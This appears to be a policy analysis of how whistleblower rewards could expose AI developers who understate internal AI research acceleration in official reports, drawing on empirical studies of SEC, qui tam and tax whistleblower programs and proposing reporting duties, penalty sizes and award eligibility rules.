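Developers have evidence that officials could examine, but it rarely shows directly whether a report is true. If a ship reported a clean discharge, a pipe that bypasses its cleaning equipment has no innocent explanation. By contrast, a log may show that AI agents ran 10,000 experiments last month, but officials couldn't tell from it how many were useful, or how many experiments people would have run without AI.

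Logs can also mislead, as the monitor on the Caribbean Princess did. If Larkfield gave an official only the logs from the teams that used AI least, every entry could be accurate and the overall picture still false. An insider could tell the official which teams were missing, much as Keays told inspectors about equipment that didn't appear in the ship's records.

The other programs also benefit from fixed standards. An inspector can check a ship's discharge against a limit of 15 parts per million of oil, and there was a fixed method for calculating MORSECORP's cybersecurity score. Larkfield, however, can choose its own baseline for measuring acceleration.

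These differences affect *q*, the chance in the earlier model that a tip ends in a sanction the government collects. It is the product of three chances: that officials investigate, that they can confirm the violation, and that they can collect the money. The values below are guesses. Only the last two chances vary, and the rest of the model is unchanged.

| Tip | Investigate | Confirm | Collect | *q* | Sanction needed |
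|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine defect at a large carmaker | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.32 | $45 million |
| Chips smuggled by a small reseller | 50% | 80% | 25% | 0.10 | $143 million |
| Larkfield's study alone | 50% | 25% | 80% | 0.10 | $143 million |
| The study, drafts and board papers | 50% | 60% | 80% | 0.24 | $60 million |

The chip tip and the Larkfield study need the same sanction, for different reasons. Officials can confirm the smuggling but struggle to collect fines for it. In Larkfield's case they can't justify a fine, though Larkfield could easily pay one.

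If better documents prove that Larkfield's managers didn't believe the reported speedup of 1.3, officials don't have to work out the true speedup. The sanction needed then falls by more than half, to $60 million, which is still sixty times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

However, few people would have all of those papers, and an insider whose papers turned out to show an honest disagreement would receive no award.

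## Whether rewards uncover more wrongdoing, and how many bad tips they bring

Christopher Keays and Kim Gwang-ho both received awards, but either man might have reported without one. Kim went to NHTSA before the agency had any rules for paying whistleblowers. To measure the effect of rewards, researchers have to compare people who could expect one with similar people who couldn't.

An award program can bring in more tips, raise the odds of detecting false reports, and lead companies to file fewer of them for fear of exposure. Tips are easy to count, but many are worthless. Detection and deterrence matter more, but they are hard to measure because better detection raises the number of violations discovered while deterrence lowers it.

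| | No awards | Awards that work | Awards that do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports filed | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Detection odds | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| False reports discovered | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| False reports never discovered | 20 | 5 | 20 |

Officials would count ten cases in every column, so their own statistics couldn't tell them whether the awards had worked.

### How much fraud nobody finds

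*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that about one in three frauds at large American companies is detected. The estimate is based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed companies, which suddenly needed new auditors while journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched them for similar frauds.

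The researchers looked only at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, when companies had no reason to expect such scrutiny. Earlier accounting research supported their assumption that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. If that assumption is right, the gap between the two groups shows how much fraud normally stays hidden. For example, if frauds came to light at 3 percent of Andersen's former clients and 1 percent of other companies, the normal chance of detection would be at most one in three.

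The best estimate was that 33 percent of frauds are detected, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. This is an upper limit, because even close scrutiny misses some frauds. The estimate also varied with the definition of fraud, from 29 percent for frauds that auditors exposed to 52 percent for misconduct that led to SEC accounting cases. These are alleged frauds, because nearly all the companies settled before a verdict.

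A false AI report is probably less likely to be detected than fraud in a listed company's accounts. Auditors, analysts and short sellers all study those accounts, but only a few officials read a developer's summary of internal-use risk. The estimate also predates the SEC's award program, which began in 2011. Researchers would need another shock like Andersen's collapse to learn whether awards have raised the detection rate since then.

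### Who exposes corporate fraud

In an earlier paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), the same three economists, Dyck, Morse and Zingales, studied who exposed the frauds that did come to light. They started with shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 against American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They dropped suits that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million, and ended up with 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had started the exposure.

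In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17 percent of these frauds, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each, auditors about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care companies bill the government heavily, so their employees can often bring a qui tam suit. The gap remained after accounting for two other possible explanations, that employees in regulated industries are more alert to wrongdoing and that flatter companies let more people see what executives do.

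But the percentages imply only about 20 health care frauds, of which employees exposed perhaps eight. The comparison also covers only discovered frauds. If journalists or auditors would soon have found the frauds that health care employees exposed, the rewards changed who exposed them first without making fraud more likely to be detected.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies new protection from retaliation, but no reward for reporting. The study found no evidence that this protection made a difference. However, its data end only about two years after the law, which is very little time for employees to learn about a new right and trust it.

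### What happens when the reward grows

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, ran a stronger test. They studied 5,138 qui tam suits filed from 1994 to 2012, a period in which three federal appeals courts made suits more lucrative in their own regions:

- In 1994, the court for the western states ruled that the Justice Department couldn't block a settlement in a suit it had declined to join.
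- In 2002, the court for Minnesota, Missouri and nearby states ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint.
- In 2007, the court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin allowed penalties far larger than the government's loss.

Trial courts elsewhere didn't have to follow these rulings, so the researchers could use those courts for comparison. After a ruling, relators filed 6.9 percent more suits in the affected courts. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 percent. If the extra money had mainly attracted worthless suits, the settled share should have fallen.

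Some of these changes could have another cause. The 1994 ruling made joining a suit the only way for the Justice Department to influence a settlement, so a rise in the number it joined doesn't prove that the evidence had improved. A longer investigation might also mean a more complicated case rather than a better one. About 2,500 suits from the period were still sealed, so the researchers couldn't include them.

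Dey and colleagues also estimated that whistleblowers earned up to $6,500 a year less than colleagues of similar age and position, even ten years later. They inferred income from people's neighborhoods, which is a crude measure. They estimated that a relator could expect an award of about $140,000. That is roughly three years' pay for an ordinary employee and three months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer.

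The two studies suggest very different effects for an AI award. The number of frauds exposed by employees for each one exposed by another outside detector was about four times as high in health care as in other industries. If an award quadrupled the chance that each of Larkfield's thirty insiders reports, from 1 to 4 percent, the chance of detection would rise from 26 to 71 percent. If it raised each insider's chance by only 7 percent, the same increase the court rulings produced in the number of suits, the chance of detection would rise to 28 percent.

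The court study has the better design, but it measures the effect of raising an existing reward. An AI award would be a new reward where none exists, which is closer to the health care comparison. The effect could be almost anywhere between the two estimates and would depend heavily on the size of the award.

### Whether companies cheat less

Deterrence would be the most valuable effect, because officials would get accurate reports without having to investigate. It is hard to measure for the SEC program because the program took effect for all listed companies at once, but Berger and Lee (2022) found a way to compare companies in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*

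By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had false claims laws that could cover financial fraud. If a state's pension fund owned shares in a company, someone who exposed accounting fraud there could already seek a reward from the state. The new federal reward program therefore increased the risk of being reported less for these companies than for companies in which no such fund held shares. After the program began, the likelihood of accounting fraud at companies without such a shareholder fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to companies with one.

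The researchers used the F-score, which estimates the likelihood of manipulation from patterns in a company's accounts, rather than counting actual frauds. This avoids the problem in the first table, where better detection hides any drop in fraud, but companies might also have learned to make their accounts look less suspicious.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the federal law that created the program, also banned retaliation, so the result combines the effects of pay and protection. There is some evidence that the money mattered. Berger and Lee found that the state laws also deterred fraud, more strongly where whistleblowers had larger financial incentives. They estimated that these laws reduced the likelihood of fraud by 11.5 percent. Lee's earlier dissertation put the figure at 7 percent.

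#### Medicare

*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) gives the largest estimate of deterrence. Leder-Luis studied four groups of qui tam suits over Medicare billing, which together produced $1.9 billion in settlements. For each group, he compared Medicare's spending on the type of care the relators had challenged with its spending on a weighted mix of similar care that the suits hadn't affected.

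In the five years after relators filed the first suits, Medicare spent $18.9 billion less than the comparison predicted. That is about ten times the value of the settlements, although the ratio varied widely among the four groups. The federal government spent less than $108.5 million on whistleblower suits in 2018, so even a much smaller effect would have paid for the program.

These were some of the biggest successful cases, so they are weak evidence about the typical suit. Leder-Luis measured the suits' effects but did not estimate what would have happened if the law had offered no reward. Some of the relators might have given the government the same information for free.

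His analysis raises a problem for any award based on a sanction. Relators earn a share of the damage already done, but much of the benefit of their reports comes from preventing later fraud. An insider who exposes a small fraud early may save the government a lot and earn very little. An AI award could have the same flaw. Larkfield's research manager would help officials most by reporting the 2.5 study within days, when the developer has done the least to be fined for.

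#### New York taxes

*The deterrence effects of tax whistleblower laws* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2025) also found a deterrent effect. It examined New York's 2010 decision to let whistleblowers sue over corporate income tax, comparing companies exposed to the law with companies in neighboring states.

According to *Protecting Tax Whistleblowers Pays Off*, the Texas McCombs business school's account of the research, the exposed companies' effective state tax rates rose by 7.1 percent on average and by 34.9 percent among the most aggressive tax avoiders. New York gained about $281 million a year. Passing the law deterred avoidance by itself, and publicity about actual cases deterred more.

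A higher tax rate doesn't prove that a company had been cheating, since a lot of tax avoidance is legal. The companies that could most easily relocate also escaped the law by cutting their number of New York sites, and they didn't reduce their tax avoidance. Similarly, if awards made a false acceleration figure risky, an AI developer could stop calculating the figure.

In all of these studies, companies had reported amounts of money under accounting, billing or tax rules. Awards might deter Larkfield less, because its executives could think no official would prove what 1.3 meant.

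### The British objections

Britain considered rewards for financial whistleblowers a decade ago and rejected them. A parliamentary commission on banking standards had asked regulators to look into the idea, and officials visited the United States to see how its programs worked. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014) gave Parliament the conclusions of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety.

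They didn't expect rewards to bring in more disclosures or better ones. IR Magazine's *UK regulators recommend against creating whistleblower rewards program* lists their other objections:

- A program would cost too much.
- It would undermine companies' own reporting channels.
- It would encourage malicious reports.
- Employees might entrap colleagues into breaking the law and then claim a reward.
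- The government would be paying people for what was arguably their duty.

The regulators also said that the American program had paid "no more than a handful" of whistleblowers, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. The criticism was fair for an SEC program only a few years old, but the regulators ignored the much older qui tam suits. Dyck and colleagues had already concluded, in a first version of their study released in 2007, that rewards helped to expose fraud without causing more frivolous suits.

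The National Whistleblower Center, an American group that campaigns for rewards, published a full rebuttal in *Creating an Effective Anti-Corruption Program* (2018). The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London security think tank, revisits the question in *Reframing the UK Debate on Financial Crime Whistleblower Rewards* and asks policymakers to weigh moral motives against the cost to people who "risk being blacklisted from lucrative careers for life".

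A 2024 RUSI report found that rewards increase the volume of credible information and reduce economic crime, according to Sadoudi (2026) in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. Sadoudi was an intern at a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The field studies support the first claim fairly well. The evidence that rewards reduce crime is more indirect, because it relies on measures such as the F-score and Medicare spending.

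British policy has since moved toward rewards. In November 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, began offering informants 15 to 30 percent of the extra tax it collects in cases worth at least £1.5 million. Whistleblower Network News reports that the interim head of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud, has also argued for rewards.

None of this answers the worry about entrapment. At Larkfield, the analyst who drafts the quarterly summary could write the figure 1.3 herself, wait for a busy executive to approve it and then report the company. To reduce her award for taking part, the SEC would have to find out who suggested the number, which it could probably learn from the drafts.

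### What is in 27,000 tips

Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before, according to the SEC. Everyone else sent about 15,000 in fiscal 2025, or roughly 60 per working day. In 2021 the average was 49 per working day, according to the journal version of *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*. Because two people can nearly double the number of tips, it is a poor measure of how well the program works.

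Tipsters classified only 11 percent of the 2025 tips, or about 3,000, as concerning corporate disclosures and financial statements. A report about Larkfield's statements to investors would belong in this category.

The SEC doesn't reveal how it decides which tips to pursue. Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, argues in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2022) that private lawyers now do much of the sorting. He calls this "outsourcing without oversight" and warns that a small group of well-connected lawyers may have captured the program. One law practice, led by a former SEC official, won about 20 percent of the awards through 2022, according to *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, an essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders.

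Experienced lawyers may win more because they turn away weak cases and present strong ones clearly. Clear presentation would help with a tip about Larkfield, since someone has to explain why 1.3 and 2.5 measure the same thing. But SEC staff may also trust lawyers they know and overlook good tips from strangers. An essay in City Journal, a conservative magazine, quotes Platt's concern that lawyers can wrap "mediocre tips in superficially compelling packaging". Because the SEC keeps the process secret, outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

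The magazine's essay concludes that the program has done more harm than good. Platt doesn't go that far, and proposes more transparency and accountability for the lawyers.

### AI-written tips and weak lawsuits

In October 2024, Schneier and Sanders predicted that AI would worsen the flood of tips. Sending a tip to the SEC is free, and outsiders can also earn awards for original analysis of public data. AI can search thousands of company filings and write a tip about every oddity it finds. A company could use it to report competitors, or to send the SEC so many minor complaints that investigators take longer to reach the company's own violations. Schneier and Sanders also thought AI could help people who lack an expensive lawyer.

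The surge in IRS submissions and the apparent growth in data-mined qui tam suits fit their prediction but don't prove it. The SEC doesn't publish a count of AI-written tips, and two people could send 12,000 tips with software much simpler than AI.

For tips about understated acceleration, forgery is a bigger danger than data mining. A language model could produce a convincing internal study, with charts, named authors and a result of 2.5. Officials could test the study by asking Larkfield for the original and checking it against the company's logs. A forgery would probably fail that test, but the check would still take time from staff who understand AI research, and an agency may have very few of them.

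Qui tam suits cost more to bring than tips, yet most of them fail too. Fewer than 30 percent of the suits that Dey and colleagues studied ended in a settlement. In Leder-Luis's data, 35.7 percent of the health care suits recovered money. The number that succeed each year has stayed around 75 since 1995, while the number filed has kept growing.

One explanation is that the additional suits are weaker, and another is that the government has enough lawyers for only about 75 good cases a year. Leder-Luis also cautions that a suit's outcome doesn't show whether it had merit, because a relator may drop a good case that costs too much and a nervous company may settle a bad one.

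Dyck and colleagues found that frivolous shareholder suits were less common in health care than in other industries. Supporters of rewards often cite this finding. It is reassuring about false accusations in general, but it doesn't measure the quality of employees' tips or of qui tam suits.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting* argues that the surge in frivolous complaints that people feared has not happened. The firm earns its living from whistleblower cases. It may be right that few people lie to get an award, but an agency can receive more useless tips than it can handle even if every sender is sincere.

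### What the filters stop

| Filter | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| SEC ban for frivolous award claims | Repeated baseless requests for money | Thousands of tips from someone who never claims an award |
| Statement under penalty of perjury | Some deliberate lies | Honest mistakes |
| Lawyers paid from the award | Cases unlikely to pay | Weak tips that take little work |
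| First-to-file and public disclosure rules | Suits that copy other suits or the news | Weak suits with new allegations |
| Government dismissal of qui tam suits | Suits the Justice Department actively opposes | Weak suits it declines to join but leaves alone |

The SEC's ban applies only to people who make three or more frivolous award claims, which they can do only after a case has finished. It doesn't stop someone from sending the agency large numbers of tips if they never claim an award.

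Lawyers help screen qui tam suits, because a relator can't represent herself and her lawyer usually gets paid only if the suit succeeds. As in the earlier model of an insider's choice, Leder-Luis assumes that the two will sue only if the expected award exceeds their total cost. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance of recovering $20 million and would keep 25 percent. Their expected award is $500,000, so they won't sue if it would cost them $600,000.

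Screening by lawyers keeps out long shots, but it also keeps out strong cases over small sums. With a 90 percent chance of winning SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million and a 30 percent share, the expected award would be $270,000. A lawyer would be even more likely to turn down this case than the long shot. If an AI award depended on lawyers to screen tips while fines stayed this low, they would reject almost all of them.

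### When a false tip does harm

Yehonatan Givati, a legal scholar who has modeled whistleblower rewards, makes the point that false reports weaken compliance only if they succeed. A company that is deciding whether to be honest compares its risk of a sanction if it lies with its risk if it tells the truth. If *p*₁ is the chance of a sanction when it lies, *p*₀ the chance when it is honest and *S* the size of the sanction, honesty saves the company

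(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *S*

Suppose the sanction is $100 million and a lying developer has a 40 percent chance of paying it. If officials never punish honest developers, being honest saves a developer $40 million in expected sanctions. If false tips lead officials to punish one honest developer in ten, it saves only $30 million. When officials correctly reject a false tip, the chance of punishing an honest developer (*p*₀) stays at zero and the incentive to be honest doesn't change.

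But rejecting tips takes staff time. If bad tips cause officials to miss some true ones, and a liar's risk of being caught falls from 40 to 30 percent, the value of honesty again falls by $10 million. Bad tips that officials reject can therefore do as much harm as those they accept when an agency has too few people to read them.

Tips about acceleration carry both risks. Officials who didn't understand Larkfield's two measures might believe an engineer who was honestly mistaken. If developers expected fines for honest disagreements, they would have less reason to report carefully and more reason to avoid writing down estimates. Officials could protect honest developers by demanding proof of what the managers believed. That would lower *p*₀, but also *p*₁, because some liars leave no such proof.

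### Whether rewards delay reports

A whistleblower whose award depends on the size of the sanction may want the wrongdoing to grow. Scheetz and Wall tested this in an experiment with office workers and managers, who read about frauds above and below the SEC's threshold for an award. Knowing about the Dodd-Frank rewards appeared to make them more inclined to delay reporting. In follow-up interviews, people seemed confused about whether the threshold applied to the fraud or to the sanction, so a clearer rule might have reduced the effect. The experiment measured intentions, and nobody had a real career or award at stake.

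The daily penalties in the two House texts could give insiders a strong reason to delay reporting. Suppose a law paid 30 percent of a fine that grew by $1 million for each day a false statement went uncorrected. An insider could earn $9 million by reporting after 30 days, or $27 million by reporting after 90 days. Even if she saw a 50 percent chance that a colleague would report first during the extra 60 days, waiting would be worth $13.5 million on average, and the government would be planning around the wrong number in the meantime.

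Reducing the award for delay can remove the incentive to wait. If the agency cut her share from 30 to 10 percent, she would receive $9 million after 90 days, the same amount she could have had after 30. She would have risked losing the award to a colleague without gaining anything. The SEC already reduces awards for delay.

Some people delay reporting even when they have no reward to wait for. At least 67 percent of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker, few of whom could have claimed an award, first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and the rest may have taken longer. A year is a long time for officials to rely on a false figure if AI is speeding up research as much as the 2.5 study implies.

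### Whether rewards empty the internal channels

Dey and colleagues found no drop after the three court rulings in how many relators complained inside the company first. Companies often argue that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government with problems a manager could have fixed quickly. If that were true, larger rewards should have caused such a drop.

In an earlier version of the research, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) reported that half of the whistleblowers in their sample had gone to the company before the government. So had half of those in Beri and Baker's thirty famous cases, where awards were rarely available. The two samples are too different for a proper comparison, but nothing in them suggests that rewards stop whistleblowers from reporting internally.

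A program's design can also make internal reports more attractive. With the SEC's 120-day grace period, an AI researcher who trusts her managers would lose little by telling them first.

An employee's trust in her company probably affects whether she reports internally more than the reward does. Dey and colleagues found that whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at companies with weak governance. According to the relators' accounts, most companies ignored their complaints, about 10 percent tried to cover up the problem and only 6 percent opened an internal investigation. Those accounts come from disputes that ended in court, so they leave out complaints that companies quietly resolved.

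## How an award for false AI reports could be built

If California added a 30 percent whistleblower award to SB 53, probably nobody would receive it. The law doesn't require developers to report their internal AI acceleration, so a Larkfield insider would struggle to show that reporting a low figure violated it. A single fine also can't exceed $1 million. A workable award needs a reporting duty that a developer can clearly violate and a penalty large enough to fund the award.

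### A report that an insider can contradict

Larkfield can defend reporting a speedup of 1.3 when an internal study found 2.5, as long as the two numbers might measure different things. A law could remove that defense by defining the measure, the baseline and the method. For instance, it might require developers to report how much faster research went in the past quarter than it would have gone without AI, and specify how to treat computing power and staff surveys.

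No method of measuring the speedup works well yet, so a fixed formula could force every developer to report a precise but misleading number. Legislators could reduce this risk by also requiring developers to list every internal estimate from the past year, with its method and result. Larkfield could still give 1.3 as its best estimate, but it would have to list the 2.5 study and explain why it rejected that result. An insider would then only have to show that the study existed and wasn't on the list, which officials could check without working out the true speedup.

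| What Larkfield would have to report | What could prove the report false |
|---|---|
| Speedup compared with no AI, by a set method | The original calculation, with a different result |
| Every internal estimate from the past year | A study missing from the list |
| Any change of method, with results under both | A draft that used the old method |
| Share of research computing power that AI agents use | Compute allocation records |

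A developer could avoid listing awkward studies by not running any, so the law would need to require at least one measure, even a crude one. It should also let everyone who worked on an estimate read the filed report, since otherwise only a handful of people could spot a contradiction between the two. And it should punish only false statements that the developer made knowingly or recklessly, so that managers who honestly doubted a study could safely explain why.

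Congress could leave the details to an agency. The June discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Commerce Department regulate the "minimum quality" of developers' reports and the methods for assessing catastrophic risk. But that power would expire after three years, and so would the reporting duties unless Congress renewed them. An insider who reported Larkfield in the second year could be waiting for her award when the duties lapsed, so the law would have to guarantee awards for earlier violations. The House text of the FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary set "approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports, which might be enough to require a standard list of estimates.

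Developers' own proposals don't settle how to measure AI risks either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's published policy framework specifies how federal law should override state law far more fully than it specifies how to measure the risks.

### How large the penalty has to be

In the earlier model of an insider's choice, money alone makes up for an AI researcher's expected loss of $3 million once the sanction reaches about $143 million if the award is 30 percent of the sanction, or about $429 million if it is 10 percent.

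The table compares three penalties. The last column adjusts for a five-year wait and the model's one-in-ten chance that a tip leads to a collected sanction.

| Penalty | Maximum sanction | Award at 10–30% | Value to the insider today |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000–$300,000 | $7,000–$21,000 |
| $1 million a day for 200 days | $200 million | $20–60 million | $1.4–4.2 million |
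| 1% of $50 billion in yearly revenue | $500 million | $50–150 million | $3.5–10.5 million |

If the program copied the SEC's threshold, a single maximum fine under SB 53 would not earn a whistleblower even the $300,000 award, because that fine is exactly $1 million and the SEC pays only when sanctions total more than $1 million.

With the daily penalty, reporting is worthwhile for the insider only if she can count on a share of at least 21 percent. If officials could choose any share from 10 to 30 percent, she wouldn't know beforehand whether she should report. If employee protection halved her expected loss, a share of 11 percent would be enough. The law would also have to specify that a violation continues until the developer corrects the record. Otherwise Larkfield could argue that the violation from each false quarterly summary ended when the next summary replaced it.

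Even a 10 percent share of a fine based on revenue would cover the whistleblower's loss. The fine also doesn't grow with each day of silence, so it gives her no reason to wait. Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1 percent of revenue for retaliation, but a legislature could apply the same rate to false reports. Awards at the largest companies would be enormous, though. At a company with $400 billion in revenue, a 30 percent share of the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

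A cap on awards could prevent that, if it isn't too low. The Justice Department's pilot award program for corporate crime, which began in 2024, offers up to 30 percent of the first $100 million that a company forfeits, or at most $30 million, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). In the model, a $30 million award is worth $2.1 million today, less than the researcher's expected loss.

These sanctions are maximums, and companies often settle for less. If Larkfield settled a $200 million penalty for half, the 30 percent award would also be worth only $2.1 million. Some insiders would need far more than any of these laws could offer. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone who stood to lose that much would need a sanction of almost $2.9 billion. An award is therefore more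 likely to persuade an engineer or an analyst than a star researcher.

### Minimum awards

A whistleblower promised a percentage of a fine gets nothing if the government imposes no fine or fails to collect it, or if officials are free to set the percentage at zero and do. The Justice Department's corporate pilot pays "up to" 30 percent, and a whistleblower lawyer quoted in Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Offers Rewards* (2024) calls the lack of a minimum "a real weakness" for people who take enormous risks.

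A fund could instead pay a guaranteed sum once officials confirm that a report is false. Suppose it pays one year after the tip. If the earlier guesses are right, a tip that includes only the 2.5 study has a 12.5 percent chance of being confirmed, and a tip that also includes drafts and board papers has a 30 percent chance.

| Insider's position | Minimum award needed |
|---|---|
| Study alone, $3 million expected loss | $26 million |
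| Study, drafts and board papers, same loss | $11 million |
| All the papers, and protection halves the loss | $5 million |

Five million dollars is a lot for a fund to promise, but it is less than a share of a large fine. A fund could also pay whistleblowers even if the developer fights the fine for years. It would need its own source of money, such as a fee on large developers, because the first whistleblowers would have to take the risk before any fines from their cases came in.

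*AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a similar use of private money, with donors paying whistleblowers half of what they lose. It argues that $500,000 or more does sway people who were counting on it for a house or retirement. This would work more like insurance than an award, since the payment depends on the whistleblower's loss and not on the fine. If a whistleblower could rely on the payment, it would cut her expected loss in the model to $1.5 million.

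#### Keeping the award below the fine

Under SB 53's present penalties, a $5 million minimum would break Beri and Baker's rule that an award should stay below the sanction. Larkfield could arrange a false report with an employee, pay the $1 million fine out of her $5 million award and split the remaining $4 million with her. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars wouldn't bother, but a small developer might. Keeping the award under $1 million would satisfy the rule, but then even an insider with all the papers would value it at less than $280,000. A minimum award can therefore make up for uncertain or slow collection, but not for a low cap on fines.

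The rule also doesn't stop two employees from cheating their employer. An analyst could slip a false figure into the summary and a colleague could report it, and the two would share the award while Larkfield paid the fine. To prevent this, the law would have to deny awards to anyone who conspired with the person responsible for the falsehood, and punish the company only if its managers knew about it or were reckless.

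### Paying part of the award early

In October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced a program that pays whistleblowers before a case ends. The Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, or WHIP, offers $10,000 to $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges for certain kinds of fraud, mostly against health care and government benefit programs. A whistleblower can still receive a larger reward later if the case produces large penalties. The department argues that people will report sooner if they know roughly how much they will get and when.

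The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) doesn't require a large fine for an award, but the information must be original and the whistleblower can't have actively participated in the fraud. The program covers fraud on Defense Department programs, so it might apply to a developer that lied to get a military contract. A false safety report to California wouldn't qualify.

Its $30,000 payments are far too small for AI staff. That amount is less than three weeks' pay for the median Anthropic engineer and 1 percent of the expected loss in the model. The program totals $25 million, according to the headline of *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* (Viviani, 2026). That sum could fund more than 800 payments of $30,000, or five minimum awards of $5 million.

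But an AI program could copy the timing. Suppose the Larkfield insider could expect $60 million in total, and the agency paid her $6 million of that a year after her tip, once it had confirmed the false report. The award's present value would rise only from $4.2 million to about $4.5 million, but the early money would matter a great deal to someone who had lost her salary and couldn't borrow against a lawsuit. The government would take on some risk. If it collects in four out of five confirmed cases, as the earlier guesses assume, one early payment in five would go to someone whose case never brought in any money.

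WHIP's first week also shows how easily officials can confuse the people they want to attract. The published rules describe discretionary payments of $10,000 to $30,000, but President Trump described an uncapped 1 percent, according to *Trump's Fraud-Tip Reward Claims Clash With Justice Department Rules* (EconoTimes, 2026). *DOJ flooded with thousands of fraud tips after cash incentive launch* (Bacall, 2026) reports that a White House official then told Fox News a tip had to lead to a conviction or a significant enforcement action, though the Justice Department's rules require only charges. Someone with $5 million at stake would want the award terms set in a statute.

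In *The Joker's Wild*, Edward Baker (2026) accepts that long waits are a problem for whistleblowers but thinks WHIP largely duplicates existing programs. That objection wouldn't apply to an award for false AI reports, which no program covers unless the developer also cheated investors or the government.

Another recent program suggests that agencies can pay quickly even after a case ends. In July 2025 the Justice Department began offering 15 to 30 percent of recoveries for tips about antitrust crimes that affect the Postal Service. It paid its first award, $1 million, less than seven months later, according to Reed Smith's *The program moves from untested to success*. The case had produced a fine of more than $3 million.

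### Who may claim

Award programs often exclude the people who know most about a false report. Foley & Lardner's *Understanding the Risk vs. Reward* (2024) explains that the Justice Department's corporate pilot presumes that legal, audit and compliance staff can't claim an award. At Larkfield, perhaps five people know both numbers. If each has a 3 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent. If the rules deter three of the five from reporting, that chance falls to 6 percent.

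| Person | Concern | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the report | Could plant the error | Full award, unless she chose the false figure |
| Safety or compliance staff | Catching errors is already their job | Award after a short wait |
| Contractor | Developer can end the contract without firing anyone | Same terms as an employee |
| Outside evaluator | Developers may refuse access | Protection and a capped award |
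| Licensed assessor under the FRONTIER Act | Already has a duty to report | Protection, no award |
| Staff who followed orders | Shares some of the blame | Reduced award |
| Person who planned the falsehood | Would profit from her own lie | No award |

The SEC's 120-day wait for compliance staff would be too long here, because Larkfield reports every three months and could file another false summary before the wait ended. Thirty days would give an honest company time to correct a mistake. A whistleblower who reports internally should also keep her place in line, as she can for 120 days under both the SEC's rules and the Justice Department's pilot.

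Outside evaluators are the hardest case. Gitau and colleagues point out that they may see a developer report only favorable test results, or design a test so that it predictably understates what a model can do. They therefore need protection. But developers give many evaluators access voluntarily, and Larkfield might stop inviting them if any evaluator could earn $60 million by finding a mistake. Beri and Baker also suggest that auditors may need less of an incentive, because finding wrongdoing is already their job. The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors from having a financial interest in the company they audit, and the chance of a multimillion-dollar award would create a similar conflict of interest.

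Excluding everyone who took part in the falsehood would go too far. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's thirty cases were complicit in the wrongdoing they exposed. A junior analyst who changed 2.5 to 1.3 on a manager's order would have the best evidence of who gave the order. The Justice Department's pilot bars anyone who "meaningfully participated" but didn't define the phrase at launch, so such an analyst couldn't know whether it covered her.

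The law would also have to settle what happens when two programs cover the same lie. If Larkfield gave the 1.3 figure to both investors and an AI agency, the insider might have a claim under both programs. The Justice Department's pilot originally excluded people who could claim under certain other programs. Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program's Bar on "Other Program" Claimants* describes a July 2026 revision that let more of them collect. An AI law could let her file with both agencies and limit only the combined payment.

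### Who receives the tip

The office that receives Larkfield's summaries would be the natural choice to handle tips, because it could immediately compare them with the filed reports. Under the June draft, that office would be the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the center would also have to speed up the adoption of AI and help companies adopt best practices, so it might be reluctant to accuse a developer of lying. The draft's channel for the public covers only safety incidents. The center's director would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's.

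The office needs people who understand AI research, whichever agency houses it. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that any agency receiving AI disclosures employ technical experts or have ready access to them. They also want the agency to publish data on outcomes and meet deadlines, and cite European rules that require an acknowledgment within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. They think people stay silent mainly because they believe nothing will happen if they report.

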